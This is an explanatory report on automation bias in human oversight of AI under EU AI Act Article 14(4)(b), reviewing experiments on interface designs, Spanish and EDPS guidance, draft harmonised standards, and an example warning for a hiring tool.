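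The choice of measure can also hide the problem. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice, counting only cases where people initially disagreed with the AI. A similar ratio for all 1,000 recommendations in the example is 98% divided by 60%, or about 1.6, before the warning and 90% divided by 40%, or about 2.3, after it. The overseer's score improves even though the number of errors more than doubles.

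Studies have found shifts of this kind. Bo and colleagues found that their interventions generally reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of displaying AI advice and found that the display changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. With one display, people overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and followed 67.8% of right advice, compared with 35.4% and 77.4% with another. If overseers of a tool with 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 shifted by the same amounts, they would catch about four more errors and reject about 91 more correct outputs.

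A warning about specific errors can prevent many of these mistaken rejections because it makes overseers suspicious of fewer outputs. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations concern the 100 applicants with career breaks. If a warning about this group has the same effect as before, but only on recommendations within the group, the overseer catches six more wrong recommendations and rejects between five and six more right ones. The benefit and harm then roughly balance if both errors are equally bad. With the general warning, they balance only if accepting a wrong recommendation is 7.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. However, the provider can write a specific warning only if it knows where its tool goes wrong.

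## Which interface designs reduce over-reliance, and what do they cost?

No interface design reliably stops overseers from accepting wrong outputs. In an influential 2021 experiment, designs that made people think before accepting an output reduced over-reliance, but later tests of similar designs had mixed results. Physicians reasoned better when the screen showed a rating of how likely each AI recommendation was to be right. Explanations often lead people to follow right and wrong outputs alike.

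Many of these designs don't tell users about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a measure can reduce a bias without making anyone aware of it. A message about automation bias raises awareness, but a screen that withholds the output for 30 seconds may change behaviour without teaching anyone that the bias exists. This difference affects which designs help meet Article 14(4)(b), because it mentions only awareness. The main experiments measured people's decisions and their opinions of the interface but not their awareness of the bias, so the best guide to whether a design raises awareness is the information it gives the user.

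### Asking for the overseer's own judgement first

Seeing an output first may pull an overseer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. A tool can counter this by asking for the overseer's judgement before it shows the output. The overseer then has to look at the evidence, and any disagreement with the output marks a case worth checking again. This is a cognitive forcing function, researchers' term for a design that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

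*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, they either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong.

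| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points in the choice of what to remove. For the whole swap, the fall from 30% to 26% was not significant. People without AI did much better on these questions than people with either kind of design, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

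The forcing designs brought no gain overall. Participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary designs. Since participants did much better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse with them when it was right. The averages imply a success rate of about 67% on those questions, compared with 72% for the ordinary designs.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether a safeguard works. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of wholly correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that was not statistically significant.

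Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's output can reduce accuracy more when the AI is better than they are. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who wrote their own assessment first scored 75%, then 82% after they saw the AI's answer and revised. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The three-point difference was not significant, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

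Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, answering first added 92 seconds to about ten and a half minutes, a statistically significant increase. The physicians didn't seem to mind, since 98% of those who answered first enjoyed using the tool, but they had volunteered for a study of AI and may have liked it more than their colleagues would. The trial did not report results separately for wrong AI answers, so it shows the added time more clearly than any reduction in over-reliance.

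It also revealed a design fault that a provider could easily copy. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chatbot before it gave its assessment, and those answers influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, but in only 3% of the others. An overseer could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The provider can avoid this problem by having the model generate its output before it receives the overseer's answer.

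People who answer before seeing an AI's answer may still give up a correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show how many more right answers they would have given up if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

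Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about violence risk.

Having overseers record their own answer before they see the tool's output seems the most promising interface measure against omission errors, because they search the case without knowing what the tool has flagged. A radiologist who reads the whole scan first will already have checked the areas the software left unmarked. But none of these experiments measured omission errors separately.

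This design mainly changes behaviour. An overseer who switches to the tool's answer could notice the switch, but they don't learn from the screen that people tend to switch too readily.

### Delaying the output or showing it only on request

Delaying the output gives people time to form their own view, which they can then compare with it. A delay is easy to build, but if the supermarket chain's recruiters review 2,400 applications a week, 30 seconds on each adds 20 hours of waiting. Less of that time is wasted if they read the application while they wait, but the delay does not ensure that they do.

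Overseers learn nothing about automation bias from a delay unless the provider explains it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the waiting screen told participants that the AI was processing the image, so they could not know that the wait was meant to make them think. A provider could use the same 30 seconds to tell overseers why the output is delayed. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people have also suggested slowing down decisions to reduce bias in American courts.

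Showing the output only on request lets an overseer finish an easy case without influence from the tool. But people can still over-rely on advice they request. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, consulting ChatGPT was optional, and the group whose advice contained errors still scored lower. People who don't ask also lose the benefit of correct outputs. The design also doesn't suit alarms, because a nurse can't request a warning about a problem she hasn't noticed. Like a delay, a button that reveals the output doesn't by itself make overseers aware of the bias.

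### Displaying confidence or uncertainty

A confidence display can direct the overseer's attention to the outputs that most need checking, but only if its figures are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the outputs marked "80% confident" are right. A display that shows the same confidence for right and wrong outputs doesn't help the overseer tell them apart.

The benchmark figure and traffic light in the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* showed the clearest benefit for professionals. One of the ordinary designs in Buçinca and colleagues' earlier experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but this did not improve decisions significantly compared with showing an explanation alone.

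People may also treat agreement between parts of a system as a sign of confidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined a photograph with technical specifications. Some of them saw what the AI had concluded from each source. People who saw the two conclusions agree followed the advice more often, although the AI was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

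A provider should check that a reliability indicator predicts the tool's errors before displaying it, because a badly chosen one can strengthen over-reliance. A good indicator takes little time to read, but it will still mark some correct outputs as low-confidence, and overseers may reject them.

Confidence figures give overseers information about the output, but do not in themselves make them aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. A recruiter can know that a ranking is only 60% likely to be right without realising that she accepts most rankings regardless.

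### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI's output look more competent, although they are meant to help people spot faulty reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises both results.

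According to *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in five studies, with 731 participants in total, that explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the output easier than doing the task alone. The reasoning, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes it, is that people check when the benefit seems worth the mental effort.

If the hiring tool ranks an applicant third and gives "six years as a store manager" as the reason, the recruiter can check that against the dates on the CV in seconds. If the reason is "strong match with successful managers", checking it takes about as long as assessing the applicant from scratch, so a busy recruiter will probably accept it.

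The newer evidence mostly supports these findings. In the used-car experiment, written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy still improved, as expected with an AI that was right three times out of four, but they did not get better at overriding its errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations did not fully offset the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

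Showing people the underlying evidence instead of the AI's account of it may reduce over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. The links were small, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

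Explanations take time to read, and their greatest drawback may be a false sense that someone has checked the output. They don't make overseers more aware of automation bias, because they describe the system's reasoning rather than the overseers' habits.

### Prompts to check specific evidence

A reminder that only says to check is easy to ignore. In Skitka's flight simulation, the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect. A more specific prompt tells people what to look for.

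Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts of this kind with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, participants reviewed a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and three of the five contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

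Over-reliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the "what if" question, and only the difference between these two was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is too strong because no prompt did significantly better than having none. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. The prompts did not significantly increase reported workload. Users found the "what if" question more helpful, although the people who had it over-relied the most.

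Prompts can also direct people to the wrong evidence. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge whether each source the AI cited supported its answer. The table covers cases in which the physician's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two answers was right.

| | Physician saw support in at least one source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
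| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the citations was useful on the whole, because the AI was right more often when physicians found support for its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians abandoned their own correct answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the study shows only an association. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in the sources.

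The AI had chosen the sources, so an error in its search could affect both the answer and the evidence for it. A prompt is safer if it directs the overseer to evidence that the tool has not selected or summarised. For the hiring tool, that evidence is the full application rather than the tool's list of strengths.

Whether a prompt makes users aware of automation bias depends on its wording. "Check the employment dates" only changes their behaviour, while "People often accept this ranking without checking the employment dates" also makes them aware of the bias.

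### Varying the display with the risk of error

A tool could interrupt overseers mostly in risky cases. It might show an ordinary screen when an error is unlikely, and ask for the overseer's own judgement first when an error is more likely. This would save time and might delay warning fatigue.

There is little direct evidence for the idea. The traffic light in the 2026 physician trial varied with the estimated risk, but it changed only the information on the screen, not the steps a physician had to take. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* recommends showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability, but the experiment did not test this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests flagging cases where the evidence is incomplete, though its results on over-reliance were inconclusive.

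The saving could be large. If answering first adds 90 seconds, using it for all 1,000 recommendations takes 25 hours, while using it for the riskiest 100 takes two and a half. But overseers may relax when they see no flag. In this invented example, the tool flags 100 recommendations, which include 30 of the 50 wrong ones:

| | Wrong recommendations | Caught without flags | Caught with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
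| Flagged | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The overseer catches six more errors among the flagged cases and six fewer among the rest, so the total doesn't change. The errors that remain may also be harder to find later, because both the tool and the overseer were confident about them. A provider that measured only the flagged cases would see the catch rate rise from 40% to 60% and miss the drop in the others.

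A flag shows overseers when to be careful, but it doesn't make them aware that they tend to be careless when no flag appears. This design could make that part of automation bias worse.

### How far the older findings still hold

The early doubts about explanations remain well supported. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it.

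The case for forcing designs is weaker than it looked in 2021. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports mixed results across interventions, several of which had no effect or a negative effect. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

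Some of the disagreement may come from differences in who was tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Five of the nine used online workers, who often earn more by finishing quickly. A design that makes a hurried online worker slow down may therefore add little for a professional who already checks. But professionals can show automation bias too, as some physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study when they gave up right answers.

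Under-reliance can be the bigger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be more common across studies of people working with AI. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%. In settings like that, a design that makes people follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong, is likely to do more harm than good. Designs that help people tell right outputs from wrong ones are better candidates.

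### Which designs fall outside the wording of Article 14(4)(b)?

Read literally, point (b) covers only designs that keep overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely. Most of the designs above fit better under other parts of Article 14.

| Design | What the overseer learns from it | Closest fit in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Whether they disagree with the tool | Paragraph 1 (effective oversight) |
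| Delay, or output on request | Nothing, unless the screen explains the reason | Paragraph 1 |
| Confidence display | How likely the output is to be right | Points (a) and (c) (limitations, interpretation) |
| Explanation | Why the tool produced the output | Point (c) |
| Prompt to check evidence | What to verify | Paragraph 1, or point (b) if it mentions over-reliance |
| Display that varies with risk | When to take more care | Point (a) and paragraph 1 |

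The two approaches with the best experimental support, forcing designs and case-by-case ratings, both fall outside the literal wording of point (b). Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act unnecessarily limits measures against automation bias to those that raise awareness. That is a fair criticism of point (b) alone, but Article 14(1) expressly requires providers to design the human-machine interface for effective oversight, and it doesn't require the interface to work by raising awareness.

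Under Article 14(1), a provider can't dismiss a delay or a first-answer box as legally irrelevant merely because it teaches overseers nothing about bias. If the provider's own tests show that its interface leads ordinary overseers to approve nearly everything, and an affordable change would prevent much of that over-approval, the argument from effectiveness supports making the change. An explanation that helps overseers interpret outputs under point (c) could still count against the provider under paragraph 1 if it makes them accept more wrong outputs.

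The requirement of effective oversight does not make any one of these designs compulsory. The experimental results conflict too much for an authority to insist that every high-risk system collect the overseer's judgement first, and for some systems the delay would be dangerous. An operator reacting to a sudden pressure drop in a gas network, for example, can't spend 30 seconds forming an independent view.

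A provider that chooses a forcing design still has to satisfy point (b), but one sentence may be enough. Next to the box for the recruiter's own assessment, the provider of a hiring tool could explain that the box comes before the ranking because people tend to accept the tool's rankings without checking. Recruiters may stop reading the explanation after a few weeks, but they will still have to fill in the box.

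## What do regulators and draft standards tell providers to do?

Spain's AI supervisory agency advises providers and deployers to train overseers and to test them with deliberately wrong outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests other safeguards in a paper on human oversight in general. Neither document is binding. A European standard on human oversight, still in draft, could carry more legal weight. The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

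### Spain's "forced error" mode

The Spanish agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guide to Article 14 on 10 December 2025. The guide came from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. AESIA describes the guide as introductory support and plans to update it as standards and Commission guidelines develop.

AESIA lists two measures for point (b), training and a "forced error" mode. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. The provider builds this mode and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses it before launch and in staff training, and analyses how people respond.

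The mode should work only in test environments, because a deliberate error during real use could lead to an actual error. The test environment should have data and cases like those the system will process in operation. The deployer can return to the test environment at any time, which fits Article 14(4)(b)'s aim that overseers "remain" aware.

AESIA gives two examples:

- An insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose.
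- A system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range.

The idea fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that practising with a system's failures helps people, but only with the kind of failure they practised. Both of AESIA's examples involve a wrong recommendation, so they test only for commission errors. Doctors who practise only with wrong doses may still not notice when the pump fails to raise an alert. A provider could add missed alerts to the mode.

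AESIA does not say how many errors a forced error test should include or how many an overseer must catch, so companies decide how to design and score the test.

The division of work also leaves a gap, because AESIA does not ask the supermarket chain to report the results of the exercise to the software firm. Suppose 30 of the chain's 50 recruiters accept an obviously wrong ranking from the applicant-ranking tool during the exercise. The chain can retrain them, but only the software firm can redesign the screen. The firm could ask for the results in its instructions for use, but it would still need to run its own tests before sale, because Article 9(6) makes the provider responsible for testing.

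### What AESIA wants overseers to learn

AESIA recommends training everyone who interacts with the system and then evaluating what they have learned. The training should cover the design measures taken under each of the Act's requirements, the monitoring interface, and the governance arrangements, including risk management. Automation bias is not a separate topic on this list. It could come up under the Act's requirements, but a provider that copied the list into a course could easily leave it out.

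For the insulin pump, AESIA wants patients trained as well as doctors and technicians, with special attention whenever a new version changes the data or the model. This attention to new versions is sensible for any tool, because staff who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong may trust the new one in cases where it makes mistakes.

AESIA explains point (b) mainly as a requirement that should make people aware that they have final responsibility for a prediction or decision. It groups point (b) with the powers to override and stop the system, as provisions that make people aware of their autonomy. This supports the view that the clause protects human autonomy, but it is one agency's interpretation, published after the Act.

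Telling people they are responsible may not change much, since it had no significant effect in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment. A forced error exercise is more promising because it shows overseers a mistake they have just accepted.

In both examples, AESIA also recommends that a person validate every output before it takes effect. The doctor can then stop a wrong dose, but after approving many correct ones, may start to approve doses automatically. Validation therefore can't serve as the safeguard against automation bias, because it is itself prone to that bias. AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final action, so a deployer could at least see how often people change the output.

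### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* in 2025. The paper covers automated decisions with or without AI and offers no legal interpretation. It is organised around common but mistaken assumptions, including the assumption that automation does not influence human judgement.

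According to the EDPS, a system's outputs can frame the choices a person sees and steer them towards a conclusion. People are especially likely to defer when the data are so specialised that they feel unqualified to disagree. They may also hesitate to override an output because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Awareness of automation bias would do little to help an overseer who already suspects an error but is afraid to act on it.

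The EDPS uses the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists to argue for safeguards such as showing users how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limitations. Both are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The EDPS paper also recommends that systems give a clear rationale for their decisions, even though its list of mistaken assumptions includes the idea that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. The experiments on explanations support its caution about explainability more than its recommendation.

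Its other main example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this "a classic case of automation bias". Frequent agreement alone does not establish bias, because officers should often agree with a tool that is usually right. Establishing it would require knowing how often they followed the tool when it was wrong.

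Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself and organise oversight accordingly. A hospital, for example, could add safeguards without first finding out what a doctor was thinking. The EDPS gives this as one reason to design interfaces that stimulate critical thinking, which is the provider's task.

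Much of the remaining advice, such as allowing enough time for review and providing fair working conditions, is for deployers. The Polish employment service shows why this advice matters. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Its advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so.

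### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

A provider gets no formal legal benefit from following AESIA's or the EDPS's advice. But if it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they then have to justify it themselves.

A standard gets there in five steps:

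1. The Commission requests it. The current request for high-risk AI is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a request from 2023.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies publish the draft for comment and vote on it. This stage is the public enquiry.
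4. CEN and CENELEC publish the final standard.
5. The Commission cites it in the Official Journal, after checking that it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has stressed that the Commission must make this check.

Standards normally go through a second vote before publication. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip it if the enquiry vote is positive. The standards were already late, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls them "long-overdue".

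### The draft standard on human oversight

The most important draft for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). BSI, the British standards body, published it for comment on 30 July 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN, its German counterpart, did so on 7 August (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026, so the draft gives no presumption of conformity.

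AESIA's guide refers to Part 1 of the standard, which under an earlier plan was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now limits Part 1 to logging, so a provider that follows AESIA's reference will find the wrong document. Part 3 appeared as a new project of the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), in March 2026, when its scope still included transparency.

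DIN publishes the contents list of Part 3 for free and sells the full draft from €105.20. Clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", consists of clause 5.5.1, on awareness of automation bias, and clause 5.5.2, on testing for it. Both are on page 21, where the next clause also begins, so the draft covers the subject in less than a page. The clause on remote biometric identification runs from page 24 to page 26.

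A provider can't tell from the headings what it would have to do. BSI describes the document as containing both requirements and guidance, so clause 5.5.2 could either require providers to test overseers or only recommend it. The heading also doesn't specify who would take the test or what result would be good enough, so a provider can't safely design a test around it.

The standard's final wording could largely settle how providers approach Article 14(4)(b) in practice. If the standard required only a notice and the Commission cited it, a provider that printed the notice would have the presumption of conformity, regardless of the arguments for a stricter reading. The main opportunity to prevent that is when the Commission checks the standard before citing it.

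### The first standard to be cited, and the international draft

The Commission has already cited a different standard, EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), which concerns how a provider organises its work so that its systems comply with the Act. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

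The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, published by the Greek standards body, has clauses on staff competence, testing, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but human oversight does not appear in any of its headings. A software firm that follows EN 18286 may therefore have good procedures for checking its hiring tool, but it gains no presumption that recruiters can remain aware of automation bias.

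CEN-CENELEC's draft *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) defines an essential requirement as one that sets the results to achieve, or the hazards to address, without specifying technical solutions. It places the Act's essential requirements in the section that includes Article 14. This definition fits poorly with the notice reading of Article 14(4)(b), because a printed warning is a means, not a result. It doesn't decide between the other two readings, since the required result could be awareness or fewer accepted errors.

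ISO/IEC has also drafted an international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC DIS 42105. The comment period in Germany ran until 16 February 2026. An international standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. European standards bodies would first have to adopt or adapt it at the Commission's request, and the Commission would then have to cite the resulting standard.

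### Should standards refer to the state of research?

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the latest state of research on automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings, and the benchmark would rise as researchers learned more. They write that the reference would ideally cover research on human-AI interaction in general, which would include the biases that Article 14 leaves out.

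Such references are common in regulatory law, and the legislators could have put one in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier chose standards because in 2025 they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act a year later, but Article 14 still has no such reference.

Laux and Ruschemeier describe two ways to put the proposal into practice. The "gold standard" could be to test each human oversight arrangement for automation bias. A cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

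They expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to have every high-risk system tested, because of the cost. If a two-hour test involved 50 recruiters, for example, it would take 100 hours of staff time, or 400 hours a year if it were repeated for four major updates. A large software firm could afford that, but a small one might not be able to. A checklist avoids most of this expense, but it can only list what has worked elsewhere, and the results of interface experiments vary a good deal between tasks and users.

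Scientific uncertainty is a harder problem. A provider that adopted a forcing design because of the 2021 research would not know whether the mixed results of later tests obliged it to remove the feature. Companies use standards largely to know in advance what will count as compliance, which is difficult if the benchmark changes with each new study. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to respond to the uncertainty by examining researchers' credentials closely and giving more weight to institutions independent of industry.

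A standard could reduce the problem by referring only to findings that several independent studies support. That would bring it close to Article 8(1), which already requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The proposal would still make clear that the relevant knowledge includes psychology as well as engineering.

### Industry influence and the Ombudsman's request

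Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry interests may capture technical standardisation. Companies that sell AI systems help write the standards, and they have an interest in a clause on automation bias that is cheap to satisfy. A reference to research would give critics an external basis for judging the clause. If the standard used a checklist instead, the committee writing it could decide which findings to include.

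Outsiders have trouble following the standards work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation acts as secretariat, notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements until the public enquiry. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for easier public access to standards and a stronger role for small firms, trade unions and civil society.

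The EESC also insists that standards must not regulate working conditions. This could limit what standards do about automation bias, since workload and fatigue contribute to it. For example, capping the number of applications a recruiter reviews per hour might reduce over-reliance more than a warning would, but it would also regulate working conditions.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has been investigating how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption of AI standards. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she acknowledged that the Commission had sent a detailed response on 12 February 2026 and provided documents for inspection. She requested a meeting by 16 June on whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency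 from the standards organisations, and also asked how it would handle public requests for documents about their work.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. The request came seven weeks after the German comment period on the human oversight draft closed, so any added transparency would mainly help people follow how the committee handles those comments and how the Commission assesses the final text.

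## What could a provider deliver, and how would it test the result?

The provider of an applicant-ranking tool could deliver a specific warning, a screen that asks recruiters for their own view before showing the tool's recommendation, a training exercise, and minimum working conditions for the deployer to provide. To test this package, the provider could hide known errors among correct recommendations and compare recruiters who have the package with recruiters who don't. Each group would need about 100 planted errors, because with only ten, recruiters could catch eight whether their oversight was good or poor.

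This example package is not an official template, and the figures about the tool are invented. The software firm's tool scores each application, ranks the applicants and recommends whether to interview them. The firm checked it on 1,000 past applications, counting a recommendation as wrong if a panel of experienced recruiters who had not seen the ranking reached the opposite conclusion. Fifty recommendations were wrong, and 30 of those concerned the 100 applicants with a career break of more than a year.

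### What the firm must document

The firm gives the supermarket chain instructions for use. It writes the technical documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies. The firm must complete it before sale and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the documentation's minimum contents, and its *Article 13* page lists those of the instructions.

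None of these provisions mentions automation bias, so the firm has to cover it under the general headings on accuracy, oversight and testing.

| Provision | What it requires | Possible entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(3)(b) | Expected accuracy, known circumstances that affect it and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups | 95% right overall, 70% right for applicants with career breaks |
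| Article 13(3)(d) | The oversight measures | The screen, the exercise and the time per application |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the oversight measures needed | Why the firm chose this screen over a cheaper one |
| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Test procedures, metrics, logs and all signed test reports | The forced error test |
| Annex IV, point 7 | The solutions adopted where no harmonised standard was applied | A detailed description of the package |
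| Annex IV, point 9 | The plan for monitoring the system after sale | Repeat tests and reports of misrankings |

Point 2(g) covers all test reports, so the firm can't file the successful test and leave out two failed ones. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, may give the Annex IV information in a simplified form.

Even if the firm built its tool on another company's language model, it can still find out where the tool errs. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing one attribute from a CV to see how the score changes, and scoring simulated applicants with varied profiles. For example, the firm could score 200 CVs twice, once as submitted and once with a two-year gap added. A sharp drop in the scores would show a weakness in the tool, because the applicants' skills are the same in both versions.

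Punzi and colleagues developed their toolkit of 488 questions with an Italian bank. One question is whether changes in another company's system could cause errors. If the supplier updates the language model, the firm's published error rates could immediately become wrong. Article 25(4), as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. The firm could use this agreement to get advance notice of updates.

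### A weak warning and a specific one

A weak warning in the instructions for use might read:

> AI systems can make mistakes. Users should remain aware of automation bias and exercise appropriate judgement.

This repeats the language of the law but doesn't help a recruiter decide which application to open. A more specific warning could read:

> People tend to accept this tool's recommendations without checking them, and to overlook applicants it ranks low. In our check of 1,000 applications, version 3.2 misjudged 30 of the 100 applicants with a career break of more than a year, and 20 of the other 900. In 27 of the 30 career-break errors, it ranked a suitable applicant too low. Before rejecting someone with a career break, read the full application and compare their earlier duties with the job description. For everyone else, check that the application shows each essential qualification.

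The second version describes the bias, as Article 14(4)(b) requires, and covers both omission and commission errors. It also tells recruiters what to do, because Cabrera and colleagues found that information about errors helps only when people can act on it. The firm should give the version number, since the rates apply only to the version it checked.

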